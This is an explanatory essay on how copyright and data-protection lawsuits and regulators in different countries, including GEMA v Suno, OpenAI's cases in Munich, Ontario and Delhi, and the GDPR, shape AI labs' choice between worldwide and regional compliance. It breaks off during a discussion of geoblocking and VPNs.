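# Lawsuits Across Borders and the Safety and Data Rules That AI Labs Adopt

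## The cases, the rules and the stages at which a model can be regulated

Companies usually train an AI model once, in one country, and then offer it in most of the world. Laws differ from place to place, so courts and regulators in several countries often examine the same model at the same time. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is an example. The New York Times and several groups of authors are suing OpenAI in New York (Mishcon de Reya, *Generative AI*, 2025). The publisher Penguin Random House and GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, have brought claims in Munich (Taylor Wessing, *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*). Data protection authorities in Italy, Poland and Austria have also opened investigations (Global Relay, *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*).

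GEMA's second Munich case is the simplest example of the difficulty. Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from written prompts, trained its model in the United States, partly on music taken from YouTube, and kept the model on servers in Germany. GEMA sued over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". On 31 July 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Suno to stop copying the songs in the United States to train a music model and storing them in such a model's parameters in Germany. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. The judgment is not final, and the court has not yet set the damages, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

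When a court in one country objects to a model that a company trained in another and that people use everywhere, the company has to decide what to change and for which users. Suno could leave the six songs out of its next model, which would alter the product for users in every country. It could also stop serving Germany, filter the songs out of the answers that German users get, buy a licence, or appeal and change nothing. Suno is not a frontier lab, the usual name for a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. But frontier labs face the same choice whenever a court or regulator objects to one of their models. The Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, over song lyrics that ChatGPT had stored and reproduced.

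### Personal data and copyright

Most of the disputes over training data rest either on data protection law or on copyright, and the two treat borders differently.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects people's rights over their personal data, which means any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for example by a name, a location or an online identifier. Almost anything a firm does with such data counts as processing, from collecting it to erasing it, and requires one of six legal grounds. These include consent and legitimate interests, which AI companies often invoke for training. Under legitimate interests, a firm may process data without consent if its interest outweighs the individual's. The firm must also keep the data accurate, and it may not reuse them for a purpose incompatible with the one for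 which it collected them. A firm with an establishment in the EU must follow the GDPR when it processes data as part of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. A firm without one must follow it when it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Some details may change, since the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks them up against the existing text.

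Copyright works differently, because no world copyright exists for a court to enforce. Under Article 5 of the current text of the Berne Convention, a treaty first signed in 1886, each member country gives foreign authors the rights that it gives its own. A composer from Hamburg therefore holds separate rights in Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom. Article 5 leaves the extent of each right, and the remedies for breaching it, exclusively to "the laws of the country where protection is claimed", so the same act of copying can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. American law has fair use, an open-ended defence that judges assess on four factors. EU law lists specific exceptions, including one for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. Copyright remains national even within the EU, and the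 Munich judges applied Germany's copyright statute to what Suno did in Germany.

Where the copying happened matters a great deal for a lab facing a copyright claim. Getty Images, a picture library, sued the image-model developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because, as Taylor Wessing notes, there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The Munich judges did rule on training in America, but they applied American copyright law to it and German law only to the running of the service, according to Pinsent Masons. In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its general counsel, Kai Welp, asks European lawmakers to help stop AI companies from relocating to countries that do not respect copyright. Training abroad protects a lab much less under the GDPR, since an office in Europe or a European user base can be enough to bring it under the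 rules.

### Who brings a case, and how it ends

In a private suit, a person or company that claims harm sues the lab. In a collective suit, one claimant or organisation sues on behalf of many. GEMA acts for its members, for example, and the authors in an American class action act for every author in the same position. The GDPR provides for a version of both. A person may sue a firm where it has an establishment or where they live, or may ask a non-profit body to sue for them. Member states may also let such bodies act without anyone's mandate. Parallel suits multiply quickly under these rules. An American judicial panel put about a dozen suits against OpenAI before one judge in New York, but nobody has the power to join those suits to the ones in Munich. Within the EU, a court may suspend a data protection case if a court in another member state already has the same one.

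A regulator can often act without going to court. Each national data protection authority can order a firm to change how it processes data or to erase data, ban the processing temporarily or permanently, and impose a fine. When processing crosses borders within the EU, one authority normally takes the lead, an arrangement known as the one-stop-shop. The GDPR also requires every member state to give its authority the power to go to court. In countries whose legal systems have no administrative fines, the authority starts the process and a judge imposes the fine.

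In the remaining kind of proceeding, the lab is the claimant. A lab that receives a binding decision from an authority may challenge it in the courts of that authority's country. News that a lab has "won in court" can therefore mean that it defeated an author's claim, or that it overturned a fine long after it changed the product that the regulator objected to.

How much a lab has to change depends on how the proceeding ends. Fines, which go to the state, and damages, which go to the claimant, both concern past conduct, and a lab with enough money can pay them and carry on. GDPR fines are large enough to make that uncomfortable. For the more serious breaches, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. An authority may also attach an order to the fine,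 and a firm that ignores the order risks another fine under the same maximum.

An injunction is a court order that governs future conduct by requiring a party to do something or stop doing it, usually with a penalty for each breach, as in Suno's case. In an undertaking, the lab makes a binding promise to the court, and the case ends or pauses. This can have much the same effect as an injunction without a judgment. A settlement is a contract between the parties that may include money, a licence or a change to the product. The parties can keep the terms confidential, which makes settlements hard to learn from.

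One judgment can include several remedies. According to Freshfields, the Munich court not only issued an injunction but also ordered Suno to account for its infringements and revenues, held it liable for damages and awarded GEMA its legal fees from before the suit. A company can also change its product before any judgment. Getty dropped its claim about the images that Stability AI's model produced partly because Stability AI agreed to block certain prompts.

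### From collecting data to answering users

A rule can apply to a model at four stages. First, the lab collects data by copying web pages, books, songs or users' posts into a dataset. Second, it trains the model by running a program that adjusts the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. The lab stores the finished weights as a file, which it can copy to any server. Third, it releases the model, either by running it on servers for users in the countries it chooses or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Fourth, the model answers users, often with a filter that checks the request or the answer.

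European regulators divide the process in much the same way. According to Global Relay, the EU taskforce on ChatGPT listed five stages (data collection, pre-processing, training, prompts and output, and training on prompts) and recommended assessing the legality of each separately. At the last stage, what a user types in Warsaw can become training data for the next model, which the lab then offers everywhere.

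The Munich court also considered the stages separately. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes four injunctions, which the table lists beside the stages. The last column gives the narrowest change that would keep the effect inside one country.

| Stage | What the lab does | What the court told Suno to stop | Narrowest local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Copies works and posts into a dataset | No separate injunction | Leave out one country's data, though every user then gets the resulting model |
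| Training | Adjusts the weights to fit the data | Copying the songs in the US to train a music model | Train a second model for that country |
| Releasing | Stores the weights and offers the model | Storing the songs in the model in Germany; offering that model there | Keep the weights on servers elsewhere and block local users |
| Answering users | Generates text, images or music on request | Producing adaptations of the songs | Filter answers for local users |

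A filter is a separate program that can check the user's country before it acts. But all the training data shape the same set of weights, so a lab that wants different weights for Germany has to make, store and run a second model. It is also hard to remove one song from a finished model. *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, Pajović's comment on GEMA's case against OpenAI, mentions internal guidelines, filters, additional licences and retraining as the ways to prevent further violations.

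Filters are the cheapest of these, but they act only on requests and answers, so when the objection is to a copy inside the weights, they don't remove that copy. Even if Suno moved its servers out of Germany, it would still be offering the model to Germans. Even if it blocked German users (geofencing), it would still have to keep the six songs out of its next training run in America. A lab that has published its weights has even fewer options, because it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

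### What a lab can do in response

Labs have roughly five options when one country makes a demand. A lab can adopt a worldwide standard, with one set of rules for all users. If the rules began in the EU, scholars call their spread the Brussels effect. It can build a regional version, in which a model, a feature or a data practice differs by the user's country. The appeal of this option depends on divisibility, meaning how cheaply the lab can split the product so that a rule applies in only one territory. It can delay a release or withdraw the product from the territory. It can pay and leave its practice unchanged. Or it can resist by disputing the court's authority, appealing or not answering. GEMA says Suno ignored repeated requests to take a licence before GEMA sued.

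Labs combine these responses. OpenAI has resisted the Munich judgment on song lyrics by appealing against it. In the New York Times case, it asked the court to dismiss parts of the claim and accused the newspaper of exploiting a bug to make ChatGPT recite articles. It also said it had committed to fixing the bug, Mishcon de Reya reports. A lab can contest a claim while changing its product, and the change may have little to do with the lawsuit.

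A licence is harder to classify. The lab goes on training on the same songs, but it has now paid for permission. Permission would help Suno a great deal, because Munich Regional Court I prohibited the copying only where GEMA has not consented. Within three weeks of the judgment Suno announced a licensing deal with BMG, a German manager of music rights. The ruling may well have helped, but the large record companies were already suing Suno in the United States, and a music licence probably takes longer than a fortnight to negotiate. GEMA had also begun to offer licensed datasets for AI training a week before the judgment, so the market was already moving towards licences. The BMG deal does not by itself supply the GEMA consent that the Munich order requires.

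## How a lab chooses between one worldwide standard and regional versions

Firms faced this choice long before AI. When California set stricter exhaust limits than other American states, a carmaker could build a separate version for California or sell the cleaner car nationwide. Legal scholars, including Frankenreiter in *Cost-Based California Effects*, call it a California effect when a firm follows the strictest rule it faces even in places where no law requires it to.

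Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, named the European version in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argued that the EU can regulate global business on its own because markets spread its rules abroad and other governments can do little to prevent it.

### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out conditions under which firms adopt one state's rules worldwide. The state's market must be so large that firms can rarely afford to leave it. The state must have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and legal powers to write and enforce rules, and it must want stricter rules than other states do. The rules must also apply to an inelastic target, meaning something that cannot easily move to another country, such as consumers rather than capital.

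A frontier lab cannot move its users to another jurisdiction, but it can train its models in a country whose copyright law suits it. Bradford's reasoning therefore fits rules about offering a model to people in the EU much better than it fits rules about copying during training.

The last condition is non-divisibility, meaning that the firm cannot keep different standards in different markets, or can do so only at a cost that makes no commercial sense. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives legal, technical and economic reasons for it. Two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority decides for everyone. An order to destroy a lab's only copy of a dataset would have much the same worldwide effect. Sometimes engineers cannot separate a service by country, and sometimes they can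 but the firm would lose its economies of scale. Reputation can matter even where splitting the product is easy, since some firms do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when firms choose to follow EU rules worldwide. These firms have a reason to lobby their own governments for the same rules, so that local competitors bear the same costs. If a government adopts them, the effect becomes de jure.

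### A forecast for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. They describe the firm's choice as a decision tree in which the firm first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or to "differentiate", meaning to offer one product that complies with EU rules and another that does not. A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the firm stays and does not differentiate.

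The tree considers both the absolute and the relative size of the EU market. Absolute size affects whether a firm stays in the EU. Size relative to the firm's other markets affects whether it applies EU rules outside Europe, because a firm with most of its customers in Europe gains little from offering a laxer product to the rest. The cost of offering two versions depends largely on how early in development they have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking", and it can leave a firm maintaining two sets of technology.

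"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 paper on the EU's draft AI Act, predicted that companies would apply EU rules worldwide, without being required to, for some of the systems the draft called high-risk. These included medical devices, legal technology and some software for managing workers. The paper estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. It rated worldwide adoption as less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional, and gave a modest chance that companies would label AI-generated content worldwide. Companies could also apply EU rules worldwide to foundation models, the general-purpose systems that frontier labs build, if compliance required fundamental changes to the model.

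Events have tested some of Siegmann and Anderljung's assumptions. They worked from the Commission's April 2021 text, which did not class foundation models as high-risk, though they warned that amendments might add rules for such models. The final Act, adopted in 2024, does include duties for providers of general-purpose models. Their tree also assumes that a firm either serves the EU market or leaves it, but labs have found positions in between. For example, the release dates collected by the Centre for the Governance of AI include models that reached Europe late. The most tested assumption is one they took from data protection, that the GDPR had already changed products outside Europe.

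### The choice as arithmetic

A little algebra makes the trade-off easier to see. Let V be the value to the lab of the strict market, and C the cost of complying there. L is the loss from applying the same rule to everyone else, for instance because the model becomes less capable or the lab gives up useful data. D is the cost of keeping two versions. If the lab ignores the rule, it faces a penalty F with probability p, so the expected penalty is pF. Leaving the market is worth zero, and the other options are worth:

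- one worldwide standard: V − C − L
- two versions: V − C − D
- ignoring the rule: V − pF

The table shows the value of each option for an invented lab with V = 100, C = 30, L = 50, D = 20 and pF = 20, and then with a higher D, a higher pF, or both.

| Case | One standard | Two versions | Ignore the rule | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20 | 50 | **80** | 0 |
| D rises to 60 | 20 | 10 | **80** | 0 |
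| pF rises to 90 | 20 | **50** | 10 | 0 |
| Both rise | **20** | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At the start, the lab does best by ignoring the rule. Stronger enforcement alone leads it to offer a regional version, which does nothing for users elsewhere. It adopts one worldwide standard only when enforcement is strong and splitting is expensive. The lab prefers one standard to two versions whenever L is smaller than D. The size of the strict market doesn't affect that preference, because V appears on both sides of the comparison, but a large market does keep the lab from leaving.

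D, the cost of maintaining a regional version, depends on the stage at which the rule applies. It is low for a filter on answers. xAI, for example, first restricted its Grok model's image editing country by country. D is far higher for a rule about what the weights contain. L, the loss from applying the stricter rule worldwide, can be negative if customers elsewhere value that rule. The lab then gains by extending it, and will do so even if a regional version would cost nothing.

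Ignoring the rule is also harder to sustain than the formula suggests. An authority can fine a lab again for defying an order, so the expected penalty grows the longer the lab refuses to comply.

A lab can instead delay release in the strict market. Suppose that both D and pF have risen, so that one standard, worth 20, is the best immediate choice. Suppose also that the model will earn money for a year, and that C, L and D are one-off costs. Waiting three months gives up a quarter of V, which leaves 75. If the lab's engineers use that time to find a cheaper way to build a regional version, and D falls from 60 to 10, two versions are worth 75 − 30 − 10 = 35. That is more than any immediate option, and the stricter rule never applies to users outside the strict market. A lab may also wait to learn what a new rule requires. Waiting is worth less if competitors win over the customers in the meantime.

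### What a lawsuit changes

A statute usually gives firms time to prepare. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and applied it from May 2018, so firms had two years to read the text and estimate C. Bradford points out that the EU relies mainly on rules that governments write in advance and enforce themselves, while the United States relies more on private lawsuits and liability after harm occurs. Labs now face both, and a lawsuit changes the calculation in several ways.

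The most obvious factor is uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly what the rule is until the last appeal ends. A 90% chance of losing 100 and a 30% chance of losing 300 give the same expected penalty, but a small company that cannot survive a loss of 300 will settle where a large one would fight. Fighting also has value because it postpones C.

Liability in a lawsuit is often retroactive. If a court awards damages for books that a lab copied three years ago, the lab owes them whether it now complies, offers regional versions or leaves the country. Because the damages are the same under every option, they don't affect which one the lab should choose, though they do give it a reason to settle. For AI models, however, past and future conduct are hard to separate. The Munich order against Suno also covers songs stored in a model, and under its reasoning a model finished long ago can still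 break the law. To comply, a lab may then have to replace its existing model as well as clean the data for the next one.

A statute imposes similar costs on every firm that serves the market, but a court order binds only the parties, so Suno's competitors may go on using the six songs until somebody sues them too. If the order's demand is broad, this raises L, because customers elsewhere can switch to an unrestricted rival. A narrow demand can instead favor one worldwide version. Leaving six songs out of a model costs almost nothing, and training a separate model for Germany would be expensive, so a lab in Suno's position would probably drop the songs for everyone.

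American litigation adds discovery, the stage before trial at which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery costs the lab money even if it wins. It can also reveal facts about training data that help claimants elsewhere, which raises p in countries where nobody has yet sued. Bradford describes a similar effect from EU investigations, which alert foreign authorities and claimants to a practice, make it cheaper to pursue, and lead to "copycat" cases.

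One worldwide standard looks better as cases multiply. If a lab receives the same demand in five countries, it incurs L once by adopting a worldwide standard. Otherwise it must build five regional versions or face five penalties. A worldwide standard works only if one rule can satisfy every country. Frankenreiter calls two standards nested when anyone who meets the stricter one also meets the other. If one court orders a lab to keep records that another country's law requires it to erase, the standards are not nested, and no single standard can satisfy both.

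Promising a worldwide standard also carries a legal risk. In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Users in the EU had to opt in, but the feature was on automatically for many Americans. As Frankenreiter recounts, American authorities made this part of the case against Facebook that ended in a $5 billion settlement in 2019. If Facebook had promised the choice only to Europeans, that charge would have been much harder to bring.

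### What websites did after the GDPR

Large firms responded to the GDPR in different ways. Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere in spring 2018, which many commentators took as proof of the Brussels effect. Amazon changed the policy on its European sites three days before the GDPR applied, but not on its American one. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, published a new policy on its German site but kept its American policy unchanged from August 2016 to January 2020. Pinterest used one text for everyone but limited certain rights in it, such as having information deleted, to users in Europe.

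Frankenreiter studied whether websites typically adopt one worldwide privacy policy or regional versions. He followed the policies of 693 websites week by week from November 2017 to October 2019. Between April and July 2018, policies grew about 17% longer on the American sites and about 60% longer on the European ones. Because longer policies may not benefit American users, he also used a hand-coded sample that included 150 of the American sites and checked each policy against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 met most of the requirements for European visitors, and 10 did so for American visitors. In all, 58 sites gave Europeans better terms.

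He then tested whether some sites treated everyone alike because of the cost of splitting. If so, smaller sites should have been more likely to choose one policy, because they have fewer users over whom to spread the cost of a second. But among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, larger sites were more likely to choose one policy, and the share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to choose one, probably because their customers care a great deal about privacy. This pattern looks more like a small or negative L than a large D.

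*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) hand-coded the policies on firms' American and European sites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy on both. The researchers consider this consistent with the view that cost leads firms to use one policy. *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with them, gives the sample as 177 firms and adds that having an EU office was the strongest predictor of whether a firm gave Americans GDPR-style terms. They suggest that European colleagues and in-house lawyers may spread the practice within a firm. An office also makes it easier for an authority to apply the GDPR and collect a fine, which could also explain the finding.

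The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a company can use a single text worldwide and still reserve rights for Europeans, as Pinterest did. Counting identical texts will therefore find more worldwide standards than counting identical rights. The rights matter more to a user outside Europe, and Frankenreiter's evidence is more informative about them.

Both of those studies looked at what firms promise, while *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) tested what firms do. Volunteers in Canada and the EU sent 80 requests to 35 multinational airlines and social media companies, asking for the data that each firm held about them. Canada was a useful comparison because its federal privacy law had not changed. Of the 20 firms that received requests from both places, 12 answered both in the same or a very similar way. Among the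 other eight, four gave the better answer to the European and four to the Canadian. Helpful answers were also more common than in two studies from 2013, at 36% against 20%, but that comparison is limited because the earlier Canadian data covered only 11 requests, all to social media firms. Mahieu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the threat of stronger enforcement, which corresponds to pF in the algebra.

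The largest study, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), examined the code of 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside companies' servers that each site contacted, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic. Right after the GDPR began to apply, the number fell by 7.6% on EU sites with EU audiences and by 2.2% on non-EU sites with non-EU audiences, to which the GDPR does not apply. This spillover did not last, and by the end of the study the non-EU sites were contacting more outside servers than before. Less popular sites accounted for most of the change.

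None of these studies examined an AI model. Websites are a fairly close comparison for a chatbot's privacy settings, data retention and content filters, which suggests that labs will often write different rules for different regions in those areas. The comparison is weaker for training, because a lab cannot apply a training rule only to European users when users everywhere share the same weights.

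### The EU as one experiment among several

Ben Crum, a political scientist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, doubts that the AI Act will repeat even the GDPR's partial success. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem, none of them knows the best solution, and no one sets the rules for the rest. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies selectively. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ. Crum places both theories on one spectrum, with the Brussels effect, in which the EU sets rules for the whole world, at an extreme and experimentalist governance at a more moderate point.

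He gives two main reasons for thinking that experimentalist governance describes the AI Act better. Privacy and defamation were familiar problems with established law before the internet, whereas the risks of AI are far less certain. The Act is also largely procedural and leaves many questions open, so other governments have less of a finished standard to copy. Early signs fit his argument. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which did not name the Act as a model. By that summer, under pressure from the American government and European companies, the Commission was considering pausing the Act's implementation.

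Most of this concerns whether governments will copy the EU, but a lab may follow European rules worldwide even if no other government does. The uncertainty matters more for the lab's choice. If the rules may soften or stop, it makes sense to wait, or to comply in a way that is easy to undo, and a regional version is easier to undo than a worldwide one. But Crum also expects AI companies to want regulation in some respects, because customers will not trust their products without it. That would lower L and make a worldwide standard more attractive, which is close to Bradford's point about reputation.

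### Did the lawsuit cause the change?

Any account of a lab's response has to consider that the lab might have made the change anyway. The GDPR researchers had this problem even with thousands of websites to compare, because the GDPR could reach sites anywhere in the world, which left no clean comparison group.

Frankenreiter found that half of the American sites added at least 10% new text to their policies between April and July 2018, compared with about 6% between the previous November and February, so the increase was unusual. He also checked whether the new text matched the GDPR's specific requirements, which a routine update would be unlikely to do.

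The timing of a change can mislead about its cause. Peukert and colleagues found that the number of outside servers placing cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a returning visitor, dropped again after October 2018 in all four groups of sites they studied. No new European rule had taken effect, but Apple had released a browser that blocked cookies used to track people across sites, and Firefox had followed with similar blocking. Firms may also act before a rule applies. Mahieu and colleagues sent their requests in the weeks before the GDPR applied, and cite evidence that firms were already complying by then. A lab that expects a lawsuit may likewise change its product before anyone files one.

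A lab's case usually involves one company and one change, so the statistical methods are of little use. The same questions still apply, including whether the change matches what the claimant demanded and whether competitors that nobody sued made the same change at about the same time. A scandal can also cause both the lawsuit and the change, in which case the lab might have acted because of the bad publicity alone. The lab's own explanation is weak evidence either way, since a company may want to look responsible to its customers and avoid admitting anything in court.

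The best evidence that a court or regulator caused a change is usually where the lab made it. If a lab changes its product only in the country whose court or regulator objected, a general engineering improvement is an unlikely cause, because it would have reached users everywhere. That comparison isn't possible when the change is worldwide. Because worldwide changes matter most for the Brussels effect, its clearest successes in AI will be among the hardest to prove.

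## When a court can judge a foreign lab, and how far its order reaches

A foreign court's penalty affects a lab's choices only if the lab might have to pay it, and a claimant has to clear three hurdles before that happens. The court needs jurisdiction, the power to hear a case against the lab. It then has to decide which country's law applies, and that law may not cover what the lab did abroad. Finally, somebody has to enforce the judgment in a place where the lab has money, staff or customers. If a claimant has an 80% chance of clearing the first hurdle and a 50% chance of clearing each of the other two, the chance of clearing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, even if the lab plainly broke the rule. The lab therefore has good reason to contest each hurdle separately.

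### Jurisdiction over the lab

A court can normally hear a case against a company based in its own country, so anyone may sue OpenAI in California. A claimant who wants to sue in their own country needs some other connection between the lab and that country.

Targeting local customers is a common ground for jurisdiction over a foreign lab. If a lab advertises in a country, charges in its currency or offers the service in its language, the courts there can usually treat the lab as doing business with local people. Under EU consumer rules, for example, a consumer may sue at home any business that directs its activities to the consumer's country, even if the business has no office in the EU.

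A court can also judge a foreign defendant because the harm was suffered locally, though this may limit what the claimant can win. Rosati (2026), in *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, describes two earlier EU copyright cases, *Pinckney* and *Hejduk*. They allow a claimant to sue wherever people can open the infringing material online, but a court with no other link to the case can award only the damage suffered in its own country. To recover full compensation, the claimant must sue where the defendant is based or where it set the infringement in motion.

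Suing a foreign lab is easier if it has a local subsidiary, because the claimant can sue a company that is already in the country. Some countries go further, such as Germany, which lets a claimant sue a defendant from outside the EU wherever it has property. German judges adapt this rule from those that divide cases among German courts, because Germany has no separate written rules on jurisdiction over such defendants, as *Muscles from Munich* (2026), a legal commentary, explains.

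The GDPR lets claimants sue where they live, so a user in Lisbon does not have to go to Dublin or San Francisco. Article 79(2) makes an exception for claims against public authorities using their official powers.

OpenAI has disputed jurisdiction in Canada and India and has so far lost in both. In 2024 a coalition of Canadian news organisations, including Torstar, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued it in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court. Canadian judges look for a real and substantial connection with the province, which they presume if, for example, the defendant does business there. On 7 November 2025 Ontario's Superior Court found that it had jurisdiction over six OpenAI companies. Wolanski and Taillieu, in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*, attribute the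 finding to the data OpenAI took from Canadian sites and users, its trademarks, its advertising and a contract. Cottier and McCann, in *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute*, report that the judge suspended the claims against four other companies in the group.

The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) by The Canadian Press, which is one of the claimants. After two years, only the location of the trial has been decided, and OpenAI has no order to obey. The first ruling may still have encouraged others to sue. In October 2026, a coalition that includes Canada's largest newspapers sued Anthropic in Ontario, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026).

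The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024. OpenAI objected that it trains its models on servers outside India and that its terms of use send disputes to the courts of San Francisco, according to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court rejected the objection. *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a summary by the Indian intellectual property firm Intepat, lists the connections that the judge relied on. ANI has its registered office and main business in Delhi, OpenAI offers ChatGPT to users across India, and ChatGPT produced the disputed answers there. ANI's location matters because India's Copyright Act lets owners sue where they themselves do business.

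The Delhi ruling is provisional. The judge was deciding only whether to stop OpenAI from using ANI's articles until the trial, and he refused. ANI appealed. On 15 September two judges asked OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December 2026 (Srivastava, 2026, *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea*).

### Which country's law applies

A court with jurisdiction does not always apply its own law. Rome II, an EU regulation, determines which law courts in member states apply to claims for wrongs outside a contract. Under Article 8, they decide copyright claims under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. A German court that hears a claim about copying in Massachusetts therefore applies American copyright law, including fair use. *Muscles from Munich* correctly predicted this before the judgment in GEMA's case against Suno. A claimant can thus establish jurisdiction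 and still have the claim decided under the law that the lab would have chosen.

In Canada the same distinction has produced one win and one loss for plaintiffs. Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, pointed out that the Ontario ruling of 2025 left open whether the alleged copying falls within the territorial scope of Canada's Copyright Act. On 24 November 2026, Canada's Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta over its Llama models. The court did so because Meta had copied the books and trained the models in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), a news report on a writing-software company's site. Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The Federal Court's decision came eleven days after OpenAI lost its appeal in Ontario. OpenAI can now use the same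 argument at trial there, although an Ontario court does not have to follow the Federal Court.

The Delhi judge took the opposite view of training abroad. He treated storage on American servers as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India and sent them abroad. In his view, the Copyright Act does not require a court to judge that last step separately. Otherwise, he reasoned, infringers could escape Indian law by moving the step offshore.

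That concern is reasonable, since a lab can rent servers almost anywhere. But a lab that gathers a dataset from the whole web accesses websites in nearly every country. If that access is enough for a country's copyright law to apply, a single copy on an American server can fall under well over a hundred copyright laws. The lab would then have to follow the strictest of them or work out which country each page came from. The Canadian and German answers fit better with the Berne Convention, which provides separate rights for each country. Few appeal courts have yet considered this question for AI training.

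A ruling can also influence courts it does not bind. The Delhi judge found provisionally that Indian law permits the training, relying partly on a 2004 decision of the Canadian Supreme Court. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, suggests that Canadian courts could follow similar reasoning. OpenAI may therefore find the Indian judgment useful in Ontario, even though it lost the jurisdiction argument in both places.

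Legislators can avoid the question of which country's law applies by tying a duty to the local market. The GDPR defines its own reach. The EU's AI Act requires providers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Rosati argues that the place of training is irrelevant under this rule. She denies that the rule is extraterritorial, because the duty arises only when a provider offers the model in the EU. She may be right in law, but because users everywhere share the same weights, the duty in practice affects training wherever it happens.

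### How far an order can reach

A court that finds a breach of its own law must still decide how much of the defendant's worldwide service has to change. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, considered this question twice in autumn 2019.

Europeans can ask a search engine to stop showing certain links in searches for their name. *Google v CNIL* arose after the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered Google to apply successful requests everywhere. Google removed the links only from the European versions of its site, then offered to hide them on every version from people searching in the requester's home country. CNIL found that insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in 2016.

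The Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links worldwide. Google had to remove them from the versions of its search engine for all member states and, where necessary, take measures to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching them through a foreign version. The court noted that many countries outside the EU have no right to have links removed, or balance privacy against access to information differently. It added that EU law did not prohibit worldwide removal either, so a national authority could still order it after weighing the rights on both sides. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020 because no French statute gave CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

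Nine days after the CNIL ruling, the EU's Court of Justice decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*. An Austrian Green politician wanted Facebook to remove a user's insulting comment about her, along with repetitions of it. After a Vienna court's interim order, Facebook blocked the comment only in Austria. The EU's e-commerce directive bars states from making hosts monitor everything users post, but the Court of Justice held that a judge may still order a host to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones that it can identify without making its own legal assessment. The court also held that EU law did not stop such an order from applying worldwide, provided that the order respected international law.

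*Google v CNIL* and *Glawischnig-Piesczek* answer different questions, though people often present them as opposites. The first sets the minimum that EU data protection law demands, while the second concerns the most that the e-Commerce Directive allows a national judge to order. Together they leave worldwide orders to national law, so an order's reach depends on the member state and on what the claimant asks for. It would be harder to judge whether a chatbot's statements are equivalent to one already ruled unlawful, because a chatbot can express the same false claim in endless new sentences. A lab is also unlikely to count as a mere host of text that its own model writes.

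The same court has since decided whether blocking visitors by country is legally sufficient if users can get around the block. The Anne Frank Fonds, a Swiss foundation, holds the copyright in Anne Frank's writings. Some of them are protected in the Netherlands until 2037 but free to use in Belgium and several other countries. In 2021, Dutch and Belgian institutions put a scholarly edition online. They blocked visitors from countries where the copyright lasts and asked everyone else to declare that they were in a permitted country. The Fonds argued that this was not enough, because a Dutch reader could still open the site with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country.

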